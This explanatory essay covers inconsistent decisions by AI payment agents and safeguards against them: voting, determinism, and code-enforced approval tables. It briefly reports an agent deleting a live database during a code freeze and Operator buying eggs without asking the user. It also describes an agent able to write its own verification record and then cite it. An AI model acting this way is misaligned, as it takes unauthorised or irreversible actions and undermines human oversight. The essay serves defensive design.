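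If all four are true, the company will sometimes lose a large sum because of a random draw that nobody could see. The category should therefore not be enough on its own to release the money. This applies only to PAY; a program can act on a single HOLD without much danger, provided somebody reads the held invoices.

There is good evidence that repeated runs on some cases give different decisions, whether through sampling, rounding or differences in the agent's reasoning. *MetaPermit* (2026) concerns software that decides whether an AI agent may take an action, which is similar to deciding whether to release a payment. The researchers put 50 authorization requests to the model MiniMax-M2.7, 20 times each. The model gave the same verdict in all 20 runs for only 32% of the requests. On average, 87% of the runs on a request matched the most common verdict, so for many requests the disagreement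 came from a few runs.

Run-to-run variation can also depend on the action. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites measurements of a clinical agent that changed its action in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. The figure was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for caution about controlled drugs. An agent's overall flip rate may therefore be a poor guide to how consistently it handles changed bank accounts.

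One run can't show how much an agent's decisions vary, because a HOLD from a steady agent looks the same as a HOLD from an erratic one. A PAY is some evidence that the agent would usually pay, since an agent that pays 99% of the time is 6.6 times as likely to return it as one that pays 15% of the time. But that is weak evidence for sending $48,000, especially if unclear cases are common among invoices with new bank details.

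Once the program has acted, running the case again can't correct the mistake. *A variance-first framing for drift and long-horizon reliability* makes this argument about agents generally, citing a coding agent on Replit that deleted a live database during a code freeze. The essay also describes "epistemic irreversibility", in which an agent settles early on a wrong account of the situation and rationalises it in later steps. If that happens in the supplier case, asking the agent to review its reasoning before paying may add little protection, because the review starts from the same wrong account. The essay doesn't measure how often this happens.

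### When the expected loss favours paying

The company can calculate how likely fraud must be before holding is the cheaper choice. Let q be the chance that the account belongs to a thief, L the amount of the payment, r the share of it that the company expects to recover, and d the cost of delay. Paying has the lower expected cost only if

q × L × (1 − r) < d

which means that q must be below d / (L × (1 − r)). With no recovery, this gives the 1% threshold mentioned earlier.

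| Share the company expects to recover | Loss if the payee is a thief | Paying is cheaper only if the chance of fraud is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $48,000 | 1% |
| 50% | $24,000 | 2% |
| 80% | $9,600 | 5% |
| 90% | $4,800 | 10% |

The table partly addresses the objection that companies can often recover some of their money. Recovery raises the threshold, and letting the agent pay makes sense if the money is nearly certain to come back. But if the chance of fraud is 30%, paying is cheaper only if the company expects to recover at least about 97% of the payment. The payment systems' rules set out how to ask for a return, but they don't justify assuming that so much can be recovered from a thief.

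Recovery also costs money. If the company spends $2,000 on staff and lawyers to get half of its money back, the threshold falls from 2% to about 1.8%. An expected recovery of 50% might mean a reliable return of half the money or an even chance of getting back all or none of it. The averages are the same, but a small company might not survive losing the full amount.

Now let the agent decide. If the chance of fraud is 30%, a payment costs $14,400 on average. With a 15% chance of PAY, and a $480 late fee whenever the agent returns anything else, the average cost of acting on one run is

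0.15 × $14,400 + 0.85 × $480 = $2,568

Holding every payment costs $480. Adding the staff time and reinstatement costs from the earlier comparison of flips raises the cost of acting on one run slightly, to $2,593.

The company would rarely notice the problem, because only 4.5% of runs (15% of 30%) would send money to a thief. In the other 95.5%, the company would either pay the right supplier or pay a late fee, and the agent would appear to be working well.

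Acting on a random draw can't beat the better of paying and holding, because its average cost always lies between the two. If the chance of fraud were 0.5%, paying would cost $240 on average, holding $480 and the draw $444, so the company should pay. The draw would help only if PAY came up more often when the account was genuine. That can't happen in the supplier case, because every run has the same evidence and none of it settles who owns the account. If only some runs consulted a bank-verification service, the decisions could contain useful information, but the company would do better to consult the service every time.

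### Asking again until the answer is PAY

A held invoice often comes back. The supplier may send a reminder, a clerk may resubmit the request, or the program may put every held invoice in the next morning's queue. Each new run gives the agent another chance to pay. If the chance of PAY is p in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one PAY in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance of PAY in each run | One attempt | Five attempts | Twenty attempts |
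|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 56% | 96% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

Repeated attempts favor a thief, even though the agent doesn't become more willing to pay, because the question stays open after a HOLD until a PAY, which is final. A thief needs only one success, so the relevant measure is pass@k, with success defined as the thief getting paid. With five attempts and a 30% chance of fraud, the average cost rises to about $8,220, even if the company pays no extra late fees.

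Stopping after a refusal or an escalation helps only somewhat. If the program resubmits only the invoices that end in HOLD, the chance of paying is 32% within five attempts and one in three with unlimited attempts.

Real attempts are not fully independent. A second email changes the input, and an agent that can see the earlier HOLD may repeat it. It may also treat the supplier's persistence as a sign that the request is genuine. A thief can change the wording between attempts and keep whatever works, which makes the calculation above an underestimate. The company can remove most of this risk by requiring new evidence before it reconsiders a held payment, since a reminder is not evidence of who owns the account.

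### Most cases are clear

The supplier case may be unusual. Most invoices come from known suppliers with unchanged bank details, and an agent may make the same decision on them every time. In Khatchadourian's compliance tests, even Claude Sonnet 4 repeated its decision on 41 of the 50 alerts.

Some models vary even less. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested five decision models of the same kind as Jev by sending each one 50 comparison questions twice. Four made the same choice every time, and the fifth did so on 96% of the questions. Finding no flips in 50 pairs is still compatible with a true flip rate of up to about 6%. The probabilities also shifted slightly between calls for all but one model, so a rule such as "pay if the probability exceeds 90%" could give different results for a case near that threshold.

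A few unclear cases can account for nearly all of the loss. For example, a company might have 1,000 invoices of $48,000 each, of which 980 are clear and 20 resemble the supplier case. The agent handles every clear invoice correctly and pays an average of three of the unclear ones, so its decisions look acceptable on 99.7% of the invoices. If each unclear invoice has a 30% chance of being fraudulent, those three payments lose $43,200 on average, whereas holding all 20 would cost $9,600.

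This objection narrows the conclusion. A company has little reason to stop the agent from paying clear invoices, but it needs a way to recognise them that doesn't depend on the agent choosing PAY. Checking that the bank details haven't changed would be a sensible start.

### Human staff vary too

People also decide identical cases differently, and companies let them approve payments. In *Noise* (2016), Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues measured this variation at two financial services organizations. About 70 professionals at one and 50 at the other spent roughly half a day putting a dollar amount on two to four realistic cases. They didn't know the study was about reliability.

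For every pair of employees, the researchers divided the difference between the two amounts by their average. If one employee says $600 and another says $1,000, the difference is $400 and the average is $800, which gives 50%. Executives expected differences of 5% to 10%, but the average was 48% at the first organization and 60% at the second. Experience didn't help much, if at all. Among staff with at least five years in the job, the averages were 46% and 62%.

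Kahneman's best-known example comes from an insurance company. In remarks quoted by Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), he describes asking about 50 specialists to price insurance for financial firms against fraud. *How noisy is your company*, strategy+business' review of *Noise*, a book he later co-wrote, reports a median difference of 55% between underwriters pricing identical policies at an insurer and 43% between claims adjusters valuing identical claims. Kahneman and his co-authors also asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected in expert judgements, and the median answer was 10%.

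No published study appears to have repeated the insurance audit, but audits in other fields have also found large differences. In *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis*, seven experts judged the disease risks of releasing birds into the wild. Their best guesses differed by an average of 94% for one disease and 151% for another. A structured discussion between the first and second rounds didn't reliably reduce disagreement, which grew for nine of the 20 quantities, fell for seven and stayed the same for four.

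*Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) found that experts' assessments of scientific papers varied more with the expert than with the paper. All the papers had already passed a quality threshold, so they were probably more alike than papers in general, which would make the differences between experts stand out.

These audits compare different people, whereas repeated runs are more like one person judging the same case twice. There is less evidence on that, but it also shows considerable variation. Kahneman and colleagues cite software developers whose estimates of the time needed for the same task differed by 71% on average between two days, and pathologists whose two assessments of the same biopsies had a correlation of only 0.61. All of these figures measure differences in amounts and ratings rather than a choice between paying and holding, so a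 company cannot use them to determine whether its clerks would change their decisions more or less often than its agent.

*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) gave people and models the same task of making decisions about disability benefits. Neither the experts nor the models showed a significant relationship between how well they thought a person functioned and whether they granted the benefit. This is a mismatch between two judgements rather than a change in decision between runs, but it is a reason not to assume that human decisions are a safe standard.

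The comparison shows that a company wouldn't be safe if it replaced the agent with one unsupervised clerk. The same four claims can be true of a person, which is why many companies require a second signature on large payments, so the comparison doesn't justify paying on one run. Kahneman and colleagues describe bank clerks as free of noise because strict rules leave them little to judge. Replacing a clerk who follows such rules with an agent that exercises judgement could therefore add variation to a process that had almost none.

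A clerk who put an invoice on hold in the morning will usually remember it in the afternoon, but an agent starts each run without that history unless the program supplies it. Repeated requests are therefore riskier with an agent.

### Small payments and average losses

Even if the program carries out a random decision, a company might accept the average loss. Suppose a shop's agent handles 10,000 refund requests of $20 each, and 3% of the customers don't deserve a refund. Paying everyone loses the shop $6,000, while having a person check every request at $5 each costs $50,000. The shop should pay without checking unless the chance that a request is undeserved exceeds 25%.

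The total is also predictable. If the undeserved requests are independent of one another, the loss will usually be between about $5,300 and $6,700, and the shop can budget for it. A single $48,000 payment with a 12.5% chance of fraud has the same average loss of $6,000, but the company will lose either nothing or $48,000.

The objection holds for small payments, so the shop can let one category from one run release the money. The case against doing this applies when a payment is large compared with the cost of checking it, or with what the company can afford to lose. But small payments can add up to a large loss. If a customer discovers a phrase that reliably gets a refund and posts it online, thousands of people may use it to get refunds, so the shop would still need a cap on its total losses.

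### The people waiting for their money

The calculations so far count only the company's costs. A delay may cost a supplier that needs the $48,000 for wages far more than the $480 late fee. If the delay costs the supplier another $2,000 and the company gives that loss the same weight as its own, the threshold for paying rises from 1% to about 5%.

For some payments, waiting is worse than a substantial risk of error. If a delay in a $400 benefit payment would leave a tenant with a $200 late-rent penalty, paying is the better choice unless the chance of fraud is above 50%. A rule of "when in doubt, hold" would work badly in that case, even though the money might never be recovered.

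Agents can also be unreliable about submitting valid cases. *AutoOnboarder* (2026) describes a system that automatically prepares an agent to fill in forms, where the agent should submit valid cases and halt on deficient ones. The researchers repeated the preparation three times and tested the resulting agents on the same 39 valid cases. One agent submitted 37, another 18 and the third only two. This variation includes differences in how the system prepared each agent, so it is larger than one would expect from rerunning a single agent. Still, an agent that submits only two of 39 valid forms makes few dangerous submissions but is of almost no use to people who need forms processed.

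The harm from holding a payment depends on how long the hold lasts. In the supplier case, a clerk could phone the supplier the same afternoon, using a number from the company's own records. If the call settles who owns the account, the company can still pay a genuine invoice on time. The call costs about $40 of staff time, so with $48,000 at stake, it is worth making if the chance of fraud is greater than 1 in 1,200.

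## What repeating the run or fixing the randomness can do

A company can settle who owns the supplier's new account with a phone call, but it may first look for a remedy that needs no staff. It could run the agent several times and combine the results, or make the agent return the same word every time, though the output would still be one word from a list of four.

### Taking a vote

In majority voting, the company runs the agent several times on the same case and acts on the most common decision. Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced it for language models in 2022, calling it self-consistency. They sampled several chains of reasoning for each question and kept the most common answer.

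If each run is right with probability p and the runs are independent, the majority of five runs is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five correct runs. If p is 0.70, voting raises the chance of a correct decision to 0.84. If p is 0.40, voting lowers the chance to 0.32, and voting over 101 runs would lower it to about 0.02. More votes make the agent's usual decision on a case more likely to win, even when that decision is wrong.

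The formula assumes a majority, but five runs can split among four words without producing one. In the supplier case, PAY gets at least three of the five votes 2.7% of the time and comes first outright 3.6% of the time. It ties for first another 8.8% of the time. If the software breaks ties by taking the first word on the list, and that word is PAY, the company pays 12.4% of the time, almost as often as with a single run. The software should therefore never release money on a tie.

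### Requiring three PAY results

A vote gives PAY and HOLD equal weight, although a wrong payment costs far more than a wrong hold. The company could instead run the agent three times, release the money only if all three runs end in PAY, and send every other case to a person. In the supplier case, the chance of three PAY results is 0.15³, or about 0.3%.

With a 30% chance of fraud, this rule cuts the average cost from $2,568 to about $527. Holding every payment costs $480. The rule does nearly as well because it nearly always holds; the three runs provide no new information about who owns the account. The rule also makes asking again less effective. A thief who gets the case reconsidered twenty times, with three new runs each time, succeeds 6.5% of the time instead of 96%.

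Requiring three runs to agree before paying delays some sound invoices. If the agent pays a clear invoice in 98% of runs, all three runs choose PAY 94% of the time, but this falls to 73% if it pays in 90% of runs.

The reduction to 0.3% depends on why the agent pays 15% of the time. Suppose a company has a large group of invoices with unverified accounts, and single runs on them end in PAY 15% of the time overall. Several patterns of behaviour fit that figure:

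| How the agent handles the group | PAY in one run | PAY in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Has a 15% chance of paying each invoice | 15% | 0.3% |
| Always pays 10% of the invoices, and has a 5.6% chance of paying each of the others | 15% | 10% |
| Always pays 15% of the invoices and never pays the others | 15% | 15% |

In the last pattern, every run misses the same information. For example, the agent might never open attachments, and 15% of the invoices might give the new account only in an attachment. The three-run rule doesn't help in that case. Distinguishing these patterns requires testing each invoice several times.

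Three PAY results are also weak evidence that the agent would keep choosing PAY. At the usual 95% confidence level, they rule out only agents that choose PAY less than 37% of the time.

The runs also need to be independent in practice. If the first run adds "new account accepted" to the supplier's record, the next two will read it. The company should therefore compare the results before it lets the agent change records or send emails.

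### How well disagreement warns of a mistake

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, a study by Mehta of Snowflake AI Research, tested these rules on agents that use tools. Agents running on Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each attempted 200 questions from the HotpotQA benchmark ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Each question requires facts from two of ten supplied passages. The agents could search for passage titles, retrieve a passage or finish with an answer.

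When an agent followed at most two different sequences of actions across repeated runs of the same question, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 41% to 65% when it followed four or more. Part of this gap exists because hard questions produce both disagreement and errors. On questions that the models generally got right, the gap was 7 to 17 percentage points for three models, and there was no gap for Claude. A payments company can still use disagreement between runs as a warning, since it rarely knows in advance which cases are hard.

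Mehta then used the recorded runs to simulate majority voting and a rule that accepts only unanimous answers:

| Model | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy of a majority of three | Share of questions where all three agreed | Accuracy where all three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 61.8% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 55.2% | 88.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 53.8% | 87.2% |
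| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 64.7% | 73.4% |

Voting helped by at most two percentage points, compared with the 5 to 17 points that Wang, Wei and colleagues reported for questions answered without tools. Mehta attributes this to early mistakes, such as searching for the wrong person, that send the rest of the run in the wrong direction. This would explain the small gain only if most runs make the same early mistake, since otherwise the other runs would outvote the bad one.

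Accepting only unanimous answers worked better for three of the models, but it left 38% to 46% of questions for somebody else to answer. Most of those didn't need to be passed on, since the table implies that Claude's majority answer was right on about 73% of the questions where its three runs disagreed. Some of the disagreement may have been about wording, because the answers were free text. An agent that had to choose one of four words would avoid that problem.

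Disagreement between runs was a better warning of a wrong answer than the model's own stated confidence. The score for each is how often the warning is stronger for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Disagreement scored between 0.65 and 0.74 for the three models in this comparison, while stated confidence scored between 0.48 and 0.55. Combining the two did not improve on disagreement alone.

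Even so, disagreement was a rough guide. With the best threshold for Claude, it flagged 64% of the wrong majority answers, but about three-quarters of the answers it flagged were right. A payments company might accept those false alarms. If its agent performed the same way and each check cost $40, the company would spend about $170 for each mistake caught. The larger problem is the 36% of wrong majority answers that went unflagged.

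The company also has to let the runs finish, because agreement between runs on the action at the second step barely predicted whether the final answer would be right, with scores of 0.49 to 0.60. Three complete runs cost only about $0.03 to $0.15 per question.

### Mistakes that every run repeats

Agreement was least reassuring on the 36 hardest questions, where the marking software rejected 52 of the agents' 61 consistent results. After one person reviewed the answers, Mehta attributed about 30% of these rejections to strict answer matching. In one case, the software rejected "Kelly Osbourne" because the expected answer was "Kelly Lee Osbourne". With more lenient marking, consistent behaviour was again associated with higher accuracy, by 9 to 16 percentage points.

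The 52 out of 61 also overstates the problem, because the study counted a question as hard if the models' average accuracy on it was below 40%, so most consistent answers to hard questions were bound to be wrong. The results for all 200 questions are a better guide. According to the table, all three runs agreed on an answer that the software marked wrong for about 7% of questions with Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, and about 17% with Gemini, so a company that trusted unanimous runs would have acted on those answers.

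Repeating the run can miss a larger share of a steadier agent's mistakes, because the agent may make the same mistake each time. Claude made fewer errors than Llama overall, but consistent behaviour accounted for 61% of Claude's errors, compared with 25% of Llama's.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found a similar pattern as models grew. They took wrong answers from Qwen and Llama models of different sizes and sampled 15 more answers to each question. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer. Larger models made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, but far fewer errors that were not self-consistent. A detector based on disagreement between answers did roughly as well as chance on self-consistent errors, and sometimes worse, because the answers all agreed.

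Different models usually had different self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5 14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. This is a reason to use several models for the three runs, though the benefit may be smaller for payments. Two models seldom choose the same wrong answer to a trivia question because there are many possible wrong answers, whereas a payment agent has only four words to choose from. In Rao and Callison-Burch's grading tasks, the language models nearly always repeated Jev's confident mistakes.

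These models are now old, and reasoning can change how often a model repeats the same error. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. Each model answered every question eight times. For both models on all five benchmarks, two wrong answers from the same model to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on a difficult science test, the chance of a match rose from 65% to 77%.

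Reasoning also reduced the share of questions answered correctly less than half the time, from 37% to 14% on average. These effects roughly cancelled out. In a wider comparison of eight models on mathematics problems, voting removed about a quarter of the errors, whether or not the models reasoned first.

Althoubi tested 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark, and giving more confident answers more weight did not reliably beat a simple majority in any of them. The effect in the 0.40 example also occurs in practice. Althoubi cites a finding by Bahuguna that voting made a correct answer less likely on 57% of the problems in the science test for one model and 66% for another.

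### Making every run the same

A company that runs its own model can combine a fixed seed with batch-invariant computation, which keeps rounding the same however busy the server is. *Vosti* (2026), which describes a system for deterministic output, notes that results can also vary because servers often store their calculations for the beginning of a prompt and may later reuse, move or redo them. Without deterministic software, an operator can't reliably reproduce the result of an old request, because it may depend on what the server was doing and storing at the time.

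*LLM-42* (2026) proposes a different way to get repeatable output. The server generates text with ordinary fast software, then regularly recomputes the most recent tokens in groups of a fixed size, so that it adds the numbers in the same order each time. If the recomputed tokens differ from the originals, the server goes back and corrects the output. This guarantees repeatable output only while the sampling settings stay the same, so lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 could still change a decision.

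Customers of hosted models have fewer options. When Khatchadourian ran his tests, Anthropic's interface did not support a seed, and Google's accepted one but did not guarantee that reusing it would produce the same output.

With any provider, a company can save each decision and reuse it when the same case comes back. If the cache compares the complete text, a reminder email with a new date will be treated as a new case. Comparing invoice numbers avoids this, but the company must then discard the saved decision when new evidence arrives, such as a completed account check.

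If runs are repeatable, an investigator can replay the run behind a disputed payment and see each step. The investigator can then change one record, such as the supplier's verification status, and find out whether the agent would still have paid. If the decision changes, the cause is the changed record rather than a new random draw. A saved decision doesn't allow this test because it preserves only the result.

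### One draw kept for good

Fixing the randomness doesn't make the decision better. If the company picks a seed at random in the supplier case, there is a 15% chance that the seed leads to PAY. Every replay will then end in PAY, so an engineer who runs the case ten times will see no variation.

A temperature of zero selects the most probable token at each step, which doesn't necessarily lead to the agent's most common decision either. Suppose another agent begins with the debt in 40% of its runs and then always pays. It begins with the new account in 35% and the deadline in 25%, and then always holds the invoice. If those openings differ at the first token, the agent will always begin with the debt at temperature zero. It will therefore pay every time, although 60% of its ordinary runs end in HOLD.

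Fixing the seed may hardly change the total number of bad payments. Suppose the agent has a 15% chance of paying each of 1,000 invoices like the supplier's, with different names, dates and amounts. With a fixed seed, each invoice always gets the same result, but the small differences in text can still lead the agent to different decisions on different invoices, so the company should still expect about 150 payments. A thief whose email leads to HOLD can also reword it and in effect get another chance of being paid.

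*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that deterministic output hides this kind of weakness. In its experiments, models that appeared perfectly reliable on the standard wording of an instruction often failed when the researchers paraphrased or reordered it. The paper distinguishes between identical output on every run, a stable distribution of outputs, and semantic stability, meaning that the outcome stays the same across repeated runs and small changes. Semantic stability matters most for the supplier's invoice, because the thief chooses the wording.

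The paper's broader case against determinism is less convincing. A company can run a case with 100 seeds and several wordings, examine the distribution of results, and still replay any run exactly. It misses the distribution only if it tests just one seed and one wording. Joshi and colleagues accept that identical output is very valuable for debugging and some audits.

### A classifier that never flips

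A company could also use a conventional classifier for the decision instead of the language model. Such a program learns from past examples to sort cases into categories. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (Atkinson, 2026) tested this for student advising, using the records of 800 Open University students at four points in their courses. Each system chose among a call from a tutor, extra material, a reminder, a lighter course load and no action.

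The classifier was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a score is below 40. The same numbers always give the same test results, so the classifier's flip rate must be zero.

Atkinson also measured flips in three systems based on GPT-4o, by repeating each case ten times and counting how often the decision differed from the first. The paper gives two sets of results:

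| How GPT-4o received the student's data | Flip rate in the main results | Flip rate in the section on repeatability |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved text summaries | 11.0% | 2.9% |
| Database and text searches | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Twelve values written out as text | 6.6% | 0.2% |

The paper's conclusion repeats the lower set. The two sets can't both be right for the same measure, and for the last system they differ by a factor of 33. The results support the claim that GPT-4o sometimes changed its decision, but they don't establish how often it did so.

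The paper also gives two different accuracy figures for the last system on day 56, 89.8% in one place and 51.9% in another. The higher figure is inconsistent with the paper's report that this system recommended action for 43.6 percentage points more students than it should have, because a system with 89.8% accuracy is wrong about only 10.2% of students.

XGBoost was trained on the output of a short rule that Atkinson wrote, and it chose the action expected under that rule 89.9% to 99.8% of the time. On day 14, always choosing "no action" would have matched the rule 91.8% of the time. The result shows that a classifier can learn a simple rule, but not that its advice helps students, and Atkinson warns against reading more into it. He also declares that he heads the company developing the wider system.

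That system includes another deterministic classifier, a small neural network. In an early test, it chose the expected action for only 8.6% of students on day 14 because somebody had exported an untrained version by mistake. The untrained version would still have had a flip rate of zero, because it was deterministic.

For payments, a classifier needs the facts in a fixed form, such as "account changed: yes". The study's facts came from clean tables. If a company uses a language model to extract them from emails, the extracted facts can vary from run to run, and the classifier will base its decision on them even when they are wrong. Training is also difficult because a company may have thousands of genuine invoices but only a few fraudulent ones.

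### Whether determinism should come before accuracy

Khatchadourian argues that regulated firms should make their agents deterministic before working on accuracy. A bank examiner may pick one flagged transaction and ask the firm to run it again. An agent with 80% accuracy and 50% determinism fails that test, because the firm can't show that the original decision wasn't due to chance. He also argues that accuracy measured on an unstable agent can't be trusted, since the agent may behave differently in production.

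He recommends starting with a small, steady model and training it further for the task, rather than deploying a model that is right 30% of the time. He would use more capable but less steady models only where a person approves each decision. The plan depends on small models staying steady after the extra training, which the study did not test.

An agent that gives the same answers on every run can still be wrong most of the time. With 38% accuracy, it makes 620 mistakes on 1,000 cases, and a replay reproduces all of them. An unstable agent with 75% accuracy makes about 250. Khatchadourian acknowledges this and adds that a repeated wrong answer that escapes review may do more harm than an inconsistent one.

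His claim that unstable accuracy can't be validated is too strong. Suppose a firm runs an agent once on each of 1,000 randomly chosen cases, and the agent gets 750 right. The estimate of 75% accuracy has a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points, whether the agent errs at random or always fails on the same cases. The agent will also handle each real case once, so the test estimates the accuracy the firm can expect if the real cases resemble the test cases.

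Khatchadourian argues that a larger sample can offset instability. He estimates that Claude and Gemini need 1.34 times as many test cases as the steadiest models, and that the least stable model needs 3.7 times as many, which he considers impractical. But a firm that moves large sums might well pay to check 3,700 cases instead of 1,000. The 3.7 is also doubtful, because his formula can't give a result above 3.5. The formula divides the variance of the model's drift rate by 0.1 and then adds 1, and the variance of a rate between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25.

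His argument about audits is stronger, because an average error rate is little help in judging one disputed payment. A firm whose regulator requires exact replay needs determinism. But a replay shows only that the agent would make the same decision again. To find out why the company sent $48,000 to the wrong account, an investigator needs the log of the original run, including which records the agent opened and whether any of them showed that somebody had verified the account.

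## Separating the model's findings from the decision to pay

Before the money moves, ordinary code can check whether anybody verified the supplier's account, so that an investigator doesn't have to find out afterwards. A company can build its whole payment process this way. The model outputs a finding on each axis, code checks those findings against the company's records, and a fixed table determines the action.

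The process depends on enforced rules, which are conditions that ordinary code checks before an action executes, whatever the model has output. The agent's reasoning can still vary from run to run, but the code blocks the payment unless the conditions hold.

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, argue that a company doesn't need identical runs. It needs to decide in advance which differences matter to the next step, and to check for those before a result takes effect. The kind of check depends on the step:

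| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible step | Software accepts or rejects the result | The company accepts the result and reviews it, or a sample, later |
| Irreversible step | Software applies a strict check before the step takes effect | A person approves the step, or the company doesn't use a model for it |

A supplier payment doesn't fit neatly into one cell because it is hard to undo, but some of the questions behind it are easy to check, such as whether the amount is below a limit. Whether a consultant's advice was worth the fee is hard to check, so a person should settle it. The paper reports no experiment, and its worked example comes from software development.

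### What the model reports and what the code accepts

For each axis, the model answers yes, no or unknown and names the record that supports its answer. A schema can require both fields. Code then looks up the record. The table below shows an invented run of the supplier case in which the model makes the most dangerous mistake it can make.

| Question | Model's answer | Evidence named | What the code finds | Answer used |
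|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company owe the debt? | Yes | Purchase order and delivery note | Both match the invoice, which is still unpaid | Yes |
| Does the new account belong to the supplier? | Yes | The supplier's email | No record that anyone verified this account number | Unknown |
| Is the amount within the agent's authority? | Yes | The $50,000 limit | $48,000 is below the limit | Yes |
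| Would delay cost more than $1,000? | No | The late-fee clause | 1% of $48,000 is $480 | No |

The model has treated the email as proof of its own claim. The code accepts only a verification record that names this supplier and this account number and was entered by an employee who phoned a number the company already had. No such record exists, so the code replaces "yes" with "unknown".

Mandl and colleagues recommend using evidence that someone can check without relying on the model, and criteria that the agent can't change during a run. For payments, this means the agent can read the verification records but not write to them. Otherwise the agent could add "new account accepted" to the supplier's file and then cite that entry as evidence.

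### The supplier case in a fixed table

Once the code has a profile, it reads this table from the top and uses the action in the first row that applies.

| What the profile shows | Action | What happens next | Profiles covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account belongs to somebody else | ESCALATE | The fraud team investigates | 27 |
| The company doesn't owe the debt | REJECT | The supplier receives the reason | 18 |
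| Nobody knows whose account it is | HOLD | A clerk phones the supplier on the number already on file | 18 |
| Nobody knows whether the company owes the debt | HOLD | The department that ordered the goods confirms whether they came | 9 |
| The amount is, or may be, above the agent's authority | ESCALATE | A manager decides | 6 |
| Debt, account and authority are all "yes" | PAY | The program releases the payment | 3 |

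The rows cover all 81 profiles. The cost of delay never changes the action, but it can determine how soon the clerk has to phone.

In the supplier case, the program can't reach PAY because that row requires "yes" for the account, and the code finds no verification record in any run. The probability of payment is therefore zero at any temperature and with any seed, however the thief words the email and however often the program retries. If the model gave separate answers but the code didn't check for the record, the agent could still pay whenever it wrongly reported the account as verified.

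The outcome can still vary between runs. If the model wrongly reports that the account belongs to a thief, the run would end in ESCALATE instead of HOLD, but the money would stay in the company's account.

A company that wants to keep the single category can instead set a minimum level of caution, which Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026) call a floor in *Governed Agentic Process Automation*. Policy sets the least cautious action allowed for a case, and code replaces anything less cautious with that action. If several rules apply, code uses the strictest. If the model's output is unusable, code follows the policy instead of filling in an arbitrary default.

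If HOLD were the minimum restriction for unverified accounts, the 15 runs in 100 that ended in PAY would become HOLD, giving 70 HOLD, 5 REJECT and 25 ESCALATE. Two runs would still end in different decisions 44.5% of the time, down from 61%, but no run would end in PAY. However, a clerk who saw HOLD still wouldn't know what to check.

### Preparing a payment before releasing it

When the table returns PAY, the program should first prepare a payment with a fixed payee, account number, amount and invoice number, which moves no money. A separate step releases the payment only after code has checked it. The personal software engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) calls this a staged commit, in which an agent proposes changes and a reviewer or automated checker puts them into effect.

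Checking the prepared payment matters because the model's description may not match it. The model could correctly report that the supplier's old account is verified and then put the new account number in its tool call. Checking the account number in the prepared payment would catch this error, which a check on the report would miss.

The company also has to give the agent a login that can prepare payments but not release them. If the agent has another tool that sends money directly, it can bypass the table. The code should repeat its checks at the moment of release, because the records may have changed. A clerk may have withdrawn the account's verification, or another department may have paid the invoice by hand. If anyone changes the amount or the account after approval, the approval should lapse.

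Researchers at Microsoft Research, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and two companies have proposed adding outside protection at this stage (Fortune, 2026). Their Agentic Risk Standard would do for agents what escrow, insurance and clearing houses do for ordinary transactions. In escrow, a third party holds the money until both sides have met the agreed conditions. This could help a company paying a stranger for goods, but it would not protect the company from the thief if the money were released to whatever account the email gave.

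### One request key for each invoice

Suppose the program releases the $48,000 and the bank's reply never arrives. The program can't determine whether the payment went through, so trying again may send the money twice.

To prevent this, the program attaches a unique identifier, called a request key, to the payment. If the bank receives the same key again, it returns the earlier result instead of making a second transfer. Programmers call such a request idempotent. If the bank doesn't support request keys, the program has to check the first payment's status before it tries again.

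According to tianpan.co, agents retry 15% to 30% of their tool calls because of timeouts and uncertainty in the model. That is one blogger's figure, but even a much lower rate would produce duplicate payments at a company that pays thousands of invoices.

The blog recommends deriving the key from the agent's run and the step number within that run. This works for a retry inside one run, but it fails if the program crashes after paying and before marking the invoice as paid. The next morning's run will have a new key, so the bank will treat its request as a new payment.

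For payments, the key should instead be built from details of the debt, such as the supplier's number and the invoice number. Every run of the same case then produces the same key, whatever path the agent took. The key should leave out the account number, or a thief who resubmits a paid invoice with new bank details would get a fresh key. If a request arrives with an existing key and a different account, the program should refuse it and alert somebody. Payments in instalments also need an instalment number in the key.

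### Telling a model to ask, and making sure it does

OpenAI designed Operator, a web-browsing agent, to ask for the user's approval before placing an order. In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery, without asking him.

The model was supposed to ask before buying, and on that occasion it didn't. If the software had withheld Fowler's card until he pressed a button, the model's failure to ask would not have mattered. The incident is not evidence of run-to-run variation, because one purchase can't show whether Operator would have asked on another attempt.

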